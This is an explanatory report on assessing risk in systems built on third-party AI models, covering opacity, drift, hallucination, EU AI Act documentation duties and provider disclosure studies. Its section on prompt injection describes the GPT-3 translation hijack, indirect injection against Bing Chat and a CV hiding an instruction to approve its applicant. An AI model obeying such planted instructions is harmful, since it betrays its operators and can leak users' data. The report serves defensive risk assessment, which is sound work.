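# Risk assessment for systems built on third-party AI models: opacity, hallucination and prompt injection

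## Systems built on another company's model

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and be built into many systems. The most familiar ones take in text and produce text, such as answers to questions, summaries of documents and computer code. Developing a leading general-purpose model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Few organisations can afford that, so most build on someone else's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products that carry out tasks for their users, and nearly all of them ran on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

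Building on another company's model saves a great deal of money, but the builder can usually only send the model text and read what comes back, without seeing how it works inside. The builder is still accountable to its own customers, and in part under the law, for what the finished system does. It also takes on the model's faults, two of which matter in almost every system. The model sometimes presents falsehoods as fact, and it sometimes follows instructions that a stranger has planted in the text it reads. Assessing the risk of such a system means working out what harm it could do, how likely and how bad that harm would be, and whether safeguards reduce the risk to a level the organisation can accept.

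### Model providers, integrators and deployers

A model provider is a company that makes a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. An integrator is an organisation that builds a system on another company's model, and a deployer is one that uses an AI system in its own work. The assessor carries out the risk assessment for the integrator or the deployer, and may be an employee or an outside consultant.

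Suppose a software firm pays Anthropic for access to Claude, builds an assistant that answers shoppers' questions, and sells it to furniture retailers. Anthropic is the model provider, the software firm is the integrator and each retailer is a deployer. A retailer that builds the assistant itself is both integrator and deployer. OpenAI is both model provider and integrator for ChatGPT, which it builds on its own GPT models. Teichmann (2026) points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that a large technology company can hold all three roles. He adds a fourth, the fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further on data from a particular field and may thereby legally become the provider of a new model.

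The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the terms used in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act uses "provider" both for a company that makes a model and for one that makes a system, so the word alone is ambiguous. It calls the integrator a "downstream provider", whether the company builds on its own model or somebody else's. "Deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

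### The layers of a system

A model is one part of a working product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

The parts are easiest to see by following one question through the retailer's assistant. A shopper types into the chat window, which is the user interface, and asks how long she has to return a sofa. The integrator's software searches the retailer's files, finds the returns policy and copies the relevant page into the text it is preparing for the model. This step is called retrieval: fetching documents and placing them in the model's input so that it can answer from them. The software also puts in the operator's instructions, standing text that the shopper never sees and that sets the assistant's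 job and limits, for example to discuss only the shop's own products. (The operator is whoever configures the system, here the integrator.)

The software then sends the whole bundle to a hosting service, which runs the model on its computers. It uses an API, the interface through which a customer sends text to a hosted model and receives its output. The hosting service may first run a filter that blocks harmful content. The model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search of the order database. If it requests a tool, the integrator's software runs it, adds the result to the bundle and sends everything back to the model, repeating this as many times as the task requires.

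The model therefore receives the operator's instructions, the returns policy, the shopper's question and the database record as one run of text, which is the source of much of the security problem.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns input text into output text | The model provider |
| Hosting service | Runs the model, handles requests, may filter inputs and outputs | The model provider or a cloud company; the integrator, if it runs an open-weight model itself |
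| Operator's instructions | Set the task, the tone and the limits | The integrator, sometimes with additions from the deployer |
| Retrieved documents | Supply facts for the answer | The integrator or deployer chooses where to look; the authors of the documents control what is in them |
| Tools | Look things up or take actions outside the model | The integrator chooses the tools and their permissions; other companies often run them |
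| User interface | Collects questions and displays answers | The integrator or the deployer |

Control is split in two rows of the table, and both cause problems. A retailer can decide that its assistant should read incoming email, but it cannot decide what strangers write in those emails. Control over tools is also split. Staufer and colleagues compared three products and judged that all three companies had limited control over what happens when their products interact with external tools. This included OpenAI, which controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent.

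An agent is a system in which a model takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. The term has no legal definition, but the European Commission advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the existing rules apply to it. Agents change the assessment because more can happen before a person looks. Staufer and colleagues found business platforms whose agents start work when an email arrives or a database entry changes, with no human involvement while the task runs.

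### What an assessor can see

An assessor of a hosted model can use only its inputs, its outputs, and whatever documents the provider has published. They can try thousands of questions and count the bad answers, but they cannot examine how the model arrived at any of them.

An open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. The parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and together with the model's design they determine how it turns input into output. Someone who has them can run the model on private machines, keep an unchanging copy, repeat a test exactly and study the calculations inside. The download usually does not include the training data. An integrator that pays a hosting company to run an open-weight model still sends text through an API and has to trust that the host runs the version it advertises.

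"Opacity" covers several separate problems here, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

The first is undisclosed training. Model providers seldom say in full what data they used or how they processed it, partly to protect trade secrets. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much these companies disclose each year, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies. The companies were among their most opaque about training data and the computing power used in training. If the test questions were already in the training data, a good score means little, and an outsider often has no way to check. Models may also know much less about some places than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models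 correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Without details of the training data, an integrator with Ethiopian customers currently has to test the model to find such gaps.

Even full disclosure of the training data would not explain a model's behaviour. Ordinary software consists of explicit instructions that a programmer can read, whereas a general-purpose model acquires its behaviour from examples, through the adjustment of a vast number of parameters, and nobody wrote down the rule that produced a given answer. The model provider has this problem too, although it has far better access. Models can give different outputs to identical inputs, and their accuracy on mathematics problems can drop sharply when a question includes an irrelevant detail. A test result for one wording is therefore weaker evidence about another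 wording than it would be for a conventional program.

Developers keep modifying their systems after release, in response to feedback and to problems that appear in use. A hosted model can therefore behave differently in June from how it did in March, under the same name and at the same address, and the integrator may learn of the change from a notice, from a customer's complaint or not at all. Such a change is called drift, whether or not the provider announces it, and it limits how long test results remain valid. An integrator that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids this problem almost entirely, but the model's training and behaviour remain just as opaque.

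The last source of opacity is the supply chain. A retailer may buy its assistant from a software firm that built it on a second firm's platform, which sends requests to a third firm's model. HubSpot's Breeze Agents, one of the products that Staufer and colleagues studied in detail, let businesses set up agents from templates, and the platform automatically picks one of OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will make of an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Web access can add more suppliers, since some business platforms reach the web through outside search or page-collection services. An assessor working for the retailer may not even know which companies to question. Contracts and a careful inventory can fix much of that problem, but testing cannot.

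### Hallucination and prompt injection

A hallucination is output that is false or unsupported by its sources but presented as fact. For example, if a shopper asks whether a lamp comes with a bulb and the product page does not mention bulbs, an assistant that says one is included is hallucinating. This is true even if the box does contain a bulb, because nothing in the source supported the answer. Other typical cases are citations to works that do not exist and invented details in biographies. Retrieval gives the model source text to answer from and lets the assessor check the answer against it, but the model can still add claims that the text does not support.

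Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside published some examples. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reproduces one in which an application asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a user's text into French. The user's text told GPT-3 to disregard the translation and print a joke phrase, and it did. The application had joined its own instruction and the user's words into a single piece of text. This is the direct form of prompt injection, in which the person typing plants the instruction.

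In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in content that the model reads, and needs no direct access to the system. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other targets. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so anyone who can get a document retrieved may be able to steer the model. David C gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the candidate for interview. The system does so, and the recruiter, who has typed nothing unusual, sees nothing wrong.

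Hallucination and prompt injection need different tests. Hallucination happens without an adversary, so an assessor can estimate its rate from a sample of ordinary questions. Prompt injection depends on what an attacker tries, so a success rate measured on one set of attacks may not hold for a cleverer set. There are theoretical reasons to expect both failures to persist, so an assessor cannot count on a future version of the model to remove them.

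### Risk depends on the use

The AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition and distinguishes risk from a "risk source", which is something that can give rise to risk alone or combined with other things. In these terms, hallucination and prompt injection are risk sources, and how much risk they produce depends on the rest of the system.

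The expected loss from a model's errors can depend heavily on the system built around it. Suppose a model gives a false answer once in 100 times, and two systems each use it to produce 10,000 answers a year. The first drafts product descriptions. An editor catches 90 of its 100 false answers, and the remaining 10 cost 20 euros each to correct, so the expected yearly loss is 200 euros. The second tells customers whether their insurance covers a repair. Nobody checks its answers, so all 100 false ones reach customers. At 5,000 euros each, the expected yearly loss is 500,000 euros, 2,500 times as much.

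Multiplying likelihood by severity is convenient, but it hides the difference between frequent small losses and a rare large one. A disaster that would cost 5 million euros and has a one in ten chance of happening each year has an expected yearly loss of 500,000 euros, the same as many small claims totalling 500,000 euros a year. A company that could absorb the small claims might not survive the disaster, which is a reason to record likelihood and severity separately as well as their product.

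The likelihood of prompt injection depends heavily on who can get text to the model. A stranger has few ways to attack an assistant that reads only the company's own manuals, but anyone with the email address can try to attack one that reads incoming email. Severity depends on the tools the system can use. If the recruiter's system can only produce a score, a doctored CV can at worst win an undeserved interview. If the system can also read other applicants' files and send email, a doctored CV might cause it to send those files to an outsider. David C puts the upper limit on severity at whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

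Tests of the model alone cannot capture the effects of the documents, tools and checks that an integrator adds, because the model provider does not know what these will be. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators who rely only on the model's documentation may be falsely reassured, and recommend testing agents with the tools the agents will use.

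## What the law requires model providers to tell those who build on their models

An integrator can test how often a model invents facts or ask the model's provider, and EU law gives it some right to an answer. Providers must give integrators documents describing what the model is for, how to connect to it and, in outline, what data it was trained on. The documents do not have to include how often the model gives false answers or how well it resists prompt injection, two of the facts an assessor most needs. Integrators still have a reasonable legal argument for getting these facts, and those that build systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment will have a stronger one from December 2027. US law gives private companies much less right to information from model providers.

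### What every model provider owes integrators

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act sets out the basic duty, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page has the current text. A model provider must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the provider's model into an AI system. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the items listed in Annex XII.

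The word "intend" lets an integrator ask for the documents before it chooses a model. Deployers do not have the same right. For the furniture retailer's assistant, the software firm can ask Anthropic for the documentation, but the retailer has to get what it needs from the software firm.

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to keep a fuller set of documents for regulators, covering how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. Providers hand these over only on request, to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and integrators have no right to read them. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training.

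Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from having to produce either set of documents. A model qualifies only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its provider publishes the parameters along with information on the model's architecture and use. An open-weight model with a restrictive licence might not qualify. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced ones. An integrator that downloads a small open-source model therefore has no right to documentation under Article 53, although it can examine the model itself.

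The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). EUbusiness adds that providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An integrator that uses an older model may therefore have to wait for its documents.

An integrator that does not get the required information can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened two days before enforcement began. The integrator fills in a form explaining why it counts as a downstream provider and how it thinks the model provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, and can attach evidence. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones, which may put off a small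 company that depends on the provider it is complaining about. The most visible enforcement so far has concerned safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents in November 2026.

### What the documents contain

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments that model providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, on which crosses beside each entry show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators. Providers should give integrators the entries marked for them without waiting for a request. The table below pairs each item on the Commission's *Annex XII* page with the matching entries marked for integrators.

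| Annex XII requires | The form gives integrators |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the types of system the model can go into | Intended or restricted uses (about 200 words); suitable or unsuitable types of system (up to 300 words) |
| Acceptable use policies | A link or a copy, or a statement that there is none |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Date of first release, date of release in the EU, and the ways integrators can obtain the model |
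| How the model interacts with outside hardware or software | Hardware needed to run the model, if any (about 100 words) |
| Versions of relevant software | Software needed, with versions (about 100 words) |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Architecture (about 20 words); number of parameters as one of eight ranges |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Types of input and output, with the maximum size of each |
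| Licence | The type of licence; any extra assets on offer, such as training data or evaluation code |
| Technical means of building the model into a system | A general description of instructions, infrastructure and tools (about 100 words) |
| Data used for training, testing and validation, including type, origin and curation | Types of data; origin, by ticking categories such as web crawling or user data; how the provider cleaned and processed the data (about 300 words) |
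| No matching item | The provider's legal name, the model's name and public versions, and any earlier models it derives from |

The form is short, and the recommended lengths of the written answers for integrators add up to about 1,100 words. In one place it also gives integrators less than Annex XII seems to require. The Annex lists the number of parameters, but only the AI Office gets the exact figure, and integrators get a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. This hardly matters for a risk assessment, since the number of parameters is little help in predicting how a system will fail.

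Some of the entries without a cross for integrators would be more useful to them. One covers the subjects, languages and parts of the world represented in the training data. An integrator could use it to look for gaps like the one about Ethiopia, but the provider is required to show it only to the authorities. The same applies to the steps the provider took to find biased or unsuitable data, its account of what it trained the model to optimise for, and evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint of the model file. Such evidence could help an integrator check that a hosting company is running the model it advertises.

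Neither Annex XII nor the form has an entry for test results, hallucination rates or resistance to prompt injection. Annex XII covers the type and origin of the data used for testing, but not the model's scores. The form has a place to list evaluation code, which an integrator could use to rerun a test, but only if the provider has chosen to make the code available. A provider could fill in every entry honestly and still leave the integrator unable to tell whether the model gives a false answer to one question in 20 or one in 2,000.

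The form is also of limited help with drift. Providers that sign the Code promise to update the documentation when they update the model, and to keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. But they promise integrators only the latest version, so an integrator that wants to compare versions of the documentation needs to save each one. Even then, a model's behaviour could change a good deal without changing anything in the table above.

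### Asking for test results anyway

Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53(1)(b) separately requires documentation that gives a good understanding of the model's limitations, and an integrator can argue that documents with no information about false answers do not provide one. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page, which contains the Act's own explanation of these duties, supports this reading to some extent. It describes the annexes' lists as minimal and explains that the duties exist because integrators need to understand the models to build them into products and obey the law.

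A model provider has two good arguments against giving integrators its test results. Legislators required evaluation results in the documentation for authorities but not in the documentation for integrators, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. The duty to integrators is also subject to the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property. Both arguments are stronger against a request for complete test sets or successful attacks than against a request for summary figures. A statement such as "the model added unsupported claims to 3% of its summaries" seems unlikely to reveal how the provider built the model. The Commission could settle the matter by adding test results to Annex XII, which Article 53(6) allows it to amend as technology develops.

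The Code gives integrators a more practical route. Its signatories promise to answer an integrator's request for additional information within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. The information must be necessary for the integrator to have a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations relevant to its system, and to meet its duties under the Act. The promise is again subject to trade secret protection.

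A specific request is much harder to refuse under this wording than a general one for "all safety testing". The firm building the furniture assistant might explain that the assistant answers customers' questions from returns policies and reads incoming email. It could then ask how often the current version of the model adds claims that a supplied document does not support, and how the provider measured this. It could also ask what share of indirect prompt injection attempts succeeded in the provider's tests, and whether the attackers adapted their attacks to the defences.

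Even the specific request could fail. The AI Act imposes few duties on the firm for a furniture assistant, so the provider might reply that the firm does not need the figures to comply. The provider might also have no figures for this kind of task, and the Code commits it to providing information but not to running new tests.

The Code binds only the companies that sign it. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither promised integrators an answer in 14 days. Providers outside the Code must still obey Article 53 and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The explanatory text of the 2026 amendments to the Act, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, describes the legal effect of such codes as limited and notes that even following one does not create a presumption that a provider has met its obligations.

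### Stronger rights for high-risk systems

The Act puts much heavier duties on companies responsible for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, and safety components in regulated products. A company responsible for a high-risk system needs to know more about the model inside it, and Article 25 gives the company more help.

The article starts by settling who that company is. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer, distributor, importer or other company takes on the duties of a high-risk provider in any of these cases:

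- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A company can meet the last condition almost by accident. If the furniture retailer subscribes to a general office assistant and its personnel department starts using the assistant to rank job applicants, the retailer has probably become the provider of a high-risk system.

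The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate with the new provider. Under amendments passed in 2026, it must, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. Failure modes are the ways something tends to go wrong, and well-known ones for language models include hallucination and prompt injection. This duty to cooperate is the closest EU law comes to requiring the information that Annex XII leaves out.

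The supplier can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the office assistant's terms of use include this restriction, the retailer would have all the duties of a high-risk provider but no right to the supplier's help. An assessor should therefore read the acceptable use policy and the list of unsuitable systems before the rest of the documentation.

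Article 25(2) also concerns suppliers of systems, such as ChatGPT, rather than suppliers of models alone. Article 25(4) covers a company that builds its own high-risk system on a model it reaches through an API. The company and its supplier must make a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the company needs in order to comply fully with the Act. The amended paragraph names AI models explicitly. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but not of general-purpose models, which creates an awkward case: an integrator can download an open-source model without ever contacting the company that would have to sign the agreement. (Some guides cite Article 25(3) for the right to information. That paragraph deals only with manufacturers of products that contain high-risk systems.)

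Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of these amendments. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026 and records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June, which may explain the other dates. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

Article 25 does not apply yet. The amendments delayed it, along with most other high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing the underlying model may count as a significant design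 change by the integrator.

### How much suppliers should have to share

Article 25(4) does not say which information is necessary or how far up the supply chain the duty extends. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) argues for limits on both. Schnurr wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include companies, regulators and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, though the paper states that they are not responsible for its contents. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service, so it has an interest in how many questions suppliers must answer.

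Schnurr would require suppliers to answer a request only if the builder of the high-risk system needs the information to meet a specific duty under the Act. Otherwise, suppliers with many customers could receive so many speculative requests that legitimate ones would have to wait. He suggests that the more a component affects the risk of the finished system, the more a builder should be able to ask about it. By that standard, the builder of a recruitment tool could ask much more about the model that ranks applicants than about a spelling checker.

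He also proposes that suppliers should, at a minimum, provide everything relevant to compliance that the builder cannot reasonably find out for itself. This rule is sensible, but it might not get an assessor a hallucination rate, because the supplier could tell the builder to put a thousand questions to the model and count the false answers. The rule is more helpful for facts that customers' tests are unlikely to reveal, such as a vulnerability that a researcher has reported privately or a change planned for next month.

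His most consequential proposal is that suppliers should have duties to the builder under Article 25(4) only if they have a direct contract with it concerning the high-risk system. He points to agents that call outside services while they run. A search company may not know that a recruitment tool is using its results, and the tool's builder could hardly sign an agreement with every website its agent might consult. Without such a limit, Schnurr argues, rules meant for high-risk systems would spread to ordinary digital services, and some suppliers might refuse to serve areas such as medicine.

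A business that builds an AI system often has no direct contract with the company that has the relevant knowledge. If it sets up an agent on HubSpot's platform, for example, its contract is with HubSpot, but OpenAI makes the model. Schnurr proposes passing information down the chain, so that HubSpot would get what it needs from OpenAI and give it to the customer. He acknowledges that the wording of Article 25(4) suggests direct exchange between the builder and each supplier, and that the article specifies little about what suppliers owe one another. His main textual support is Recital 88, which refers to components that the builder has incorporated into its system. A chain is easier to run than dozens of separate agreements, but it fails if any link is missing. If HubSpot had never obtained OpenAI's test results, it could not pass them on, and under Schnurr's reading the customer would have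 no claim against OpenAI.

Schnurr cites several researchers who concluded that builders in complex supply chains cannot fully meet the Act's requirements on their own. He also discusses a proposal by Allison and colleagues that every company in the chain should be accountable to the others, largely through sharing information. They have a strong practical point, since a duty that covers only a builder's direct suppliers does little for a builder who needs information from companies further up the chain. The EU's legislators went some way towards this view when they added failure modes and access for testing to Article 25(2). They did not add the same list to Article 25(4), so a company that supplies only a model can argue that the list does not apply to it.

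Schnurr would also let suppliers avoid Article 25(4) by ruling out high-risk use, although the paragraph contains no such exception. He would deny the exception to a supplier that knew about the use and accepted it, for example one that had marketed its model for recruitment. If a supplier's sales team recommends a use that its terms forbid, the integrator has reason to keep the sales material, which could help show that the supplier accepted the use.

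Trade secrets complicate every version of the duty. Suppliers want to protect source code and model parameters, and may regard performance figures as commercially sensitive. Details of an unrepaired vulnerability could also help attackers. Schnurr proposes publishing general information, sharing more sensitive facts under confidentiality agreements, and sending the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted third party. He accepts that Article 25(4) provides no independent legal basis for the last option. That option would also be of limited use to an assessor, who would learn that the regulator or third party considered the supplier's testing adequate but would have no failure rate to use in a calculation.

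Despite these limits, the paper's list of what suppliers might share about accuracy and security is generous. It includes average performance, how performance varies between uses and over time, what can make it deteriorate, how the supplier measured it, and possible vulnerabilities and safeguards. Schnurr offers the list as a basis for discussion and regards the Code's form as a starting point that builders of high-risk systems may need to add to. A paper with corporate backing therefore treats much of the information that Annex XII omits as reasonable to share.

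### Putting the information in the contract

There is still little official help with these agreements. The amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 25 but sets no deadline, and it allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms but does not require it to. In January 2026 the Commission announced on its page *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) that practical guidance would follow during the year. In June, Schnurr was still asking for guidance on Article 25. The Commission's page on Article 25, which carries the text in force from 27 July, links to neither guidelines nor model terms, whereas its page on Article 53 links to guidelines on model providers' duties. Integrators negotiating now will probably have to write their own terms.

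A contract can also fill gaps for systems that are not high-risk, where Article 25 does not help. Most of the clauses below adapt Schnurr's suggestions to hallucination, prompt injection and drift.

| Clause | Why an assessor would want it |
|---|---|
| A summary of test results for the exact model version, with the test conditions | Annex XII and the Code's form do not require one |
| A reply to reasonable questions within 14 days | The integrator can hold the supplier to the deadline even if the supplier has not signed the Code |
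| Notice of model changes and newly found vulnerabilities | The integrator can repeat its tests before customers notice a difference |
| Access to relevant logs that the supplier holds | The integrator may otherwise be unable to reconstruct an incident |
| News of serious incidents in other customers' systems that use the same model | Another company may discover a fault first |
| A promise to obtain the same information from the supplier's own suppliers | The integrator has no contract with those companies |
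| An agreed remedy if the supplier cannot or will not answer | The integrator can leave, or delay its launch, without a dispute |

The contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes, because an integrator cannot ask about a change it does not know about. Schnurr therefore recommends combining information the supplier sends unprompted with information the integrator requests.

A firm's bargaining power limits what it can obtain from a model provider. A bank spending millions on a model can negotiate, while a ten-person software firm usually accepts the standard terms on a website. Schnurr recognises that unequal power and knowledge may prevent the parties from settling everything by agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may break down in a serious incident, when it is most needed. For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) should improve the small firm's position once it applies,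 because the supplier will then also need a written agreement. Until then, the firm's main leverage is that it can choose another model.

### Disclosure rules in the United States

US disclosure rules apply to particular buyers, uses or dangers. None of the main ones gives a private integrator a general right to documents about a model.

The federal government has secured the most information for itself, as a customer. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04 on buying large language models. It implements an order that federal agencies should buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card, which summarises things like training, known risks and test scores. They can ask for more detail, including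 on evaluations, if they need it. A federal agency can therefore obtain test results that Annex XII does not promise a European integrator. The memorandum gives private companies nothing directly, but they benefit if a vendor publishes the same card for everyone.

Colorado took an approach closer to Europe's. Its 2024 artificial intelligence act, Senate Bill 24-205, required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers documentation on the system's known limitations, the type of training data and how the developer had evaluated its performance. This went further than Annex XII because the information went to deployers and included evaluation. However, the law focused on discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and the developer of a hiring system would often be the integrator rather than the company that made the underlying model. Legislators postponed the start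 of the law to 30 June 2026 and took it up again in their 2026 session, so a deployer should check the current text before relying on any of these duties.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to companies that develop the most advanced models. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 also requires a public report with each new advanced model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. These publications may help a deployer judge how carefully a provider works. But they concern dangers such as mass casualties, so a retailer will not learn from them how often its assistant misstates the returns policy. SB 53 requires developers to give people a way to contact them, but not to answer customers'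 questions.

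## What model providers disclose in practice

Model providers usually disclose what a model is good at, which uses they forbid and when the model last changed, but they disclose much less about how often it fails. Many publish no failure rates. Others publish rates from tests that differ so much that an assessor can rarely use them to compare two models or to predict how a particular system will behave.

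Providers publish most of this information in model cards and system cards. A model card is a description, usually short, that the provider posts where people download the model or buy access to it. A system card is a longer report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards.

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies that make foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the team compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the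 time. Each company could then reply before the scores became final.

IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The answers to individual questions are more useful to an assessor than these totals.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
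| A list of the safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Results of tests of its safeguards | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the ability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |

Most companies listed their risks and safeguards, but few reported whether the safeguards worked. Their highest average score, 75%, was on a group of questions that included whether they gave integrators protection against attacks or advice on it. An integrator can often learn which filter to switch on, but seldom how many attacks it stops. The change logs are also less helpful than they look, because at least six companies, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, did not explain how they number and retire versions.

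Small differences in the total scores mean little. The paper gives Anthropic's score as 46 in one passage and 43 in another. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies replied, so companies that engage with the researchers have an advantage. The fall in the average since 2024 is also hard to interpret, because the team kept only nine of the previous year's questions unchanged and made some of the others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

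Searchers may also miss information that a provider has disclosed. For the six companies that did not submit reports, the team ran an AI agent alongside its own search. The agent found more information than the researchers on 8 to 17 questions per company, and less on 4 to 16. An assessor who cannot find a test result should ask the provider for it before recording that it does not exist.

### How well they document individual models

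*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) scored the documentation of 39 models from 13 providers. Staff at Bundesdruckerei, a German state-owned company, designed the benchmark to help public authorities choose models. They based 20 questions on the European Commission's documentation form and added one on whether the provider had signed the Code of Practice. Each answer earned 0 points for no information, 1 for partial information or 2 for clear information, for a maximum of 42. They looked only at providers' websites, official model cards and the developers' technical papers.

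The average was 26.9 points, or 64%. Providers almost always described a model's architecture, but they fully explained how they had selected and cleaned the training data for only seven of the 39 models. They scored worst on describing the types of AI system a model suits, which they did for only one model. Dalerci and colleagues point out that providers prefer to market their models as suitable for almost anything.

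This is a serious gap for an integrator, because Annex XII lists this information. It does not prove that the providers of the 38 models are breaking the law, because they may give integrators the information privately, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are old enough that the later deadline of August 2027 applies.

A high score in this study is weak evidence that a provider keeps its integrators well informed. Dalerci and colleagues based their questions on the information the AI Office can request and did not separately include the additional information owed to integrators. Like the Commission's form, the questions omit hallucination rates. Providers that had signed the Code averaged 27.6 points and the others 26.3, a negligible difference, although some of the signatories' models predate the Code.

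The lowest score, 18, went to a model that Nous Research made by fine-tuning one of Mistral's. Fine-tuners usually describe their own changes and leave out the original model's training. An integrator that uses a fine-tuned model needs documents from both companies and may not have a contract with either.

Documentation is even more uneven among models that anyone can download. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as of January 2026. They searched the model cards for words connected with risks listed by NIST, the US standards agency. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card and 376 had some safety information, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the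 variation in how much of this information the cards contained.

The figure of 376 is probably too high, because a keyword search cannot distinguish a careful test report from a stock warning. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often warned that a model might produce harmful content but did not explain how the developer had tested it or what had gone wrong. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard form that they had trained a model on another model's output, so an integrator may have no way of knowing which other model's faults the model has inherited.

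Chae and colleagues counted 21% of the models in their sample as having a usage policy. They excluded Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would have raised the share to about 40%. Their choice is reasonable, since an integrator who read only the card and the licence would not know that the policy existed.

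Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

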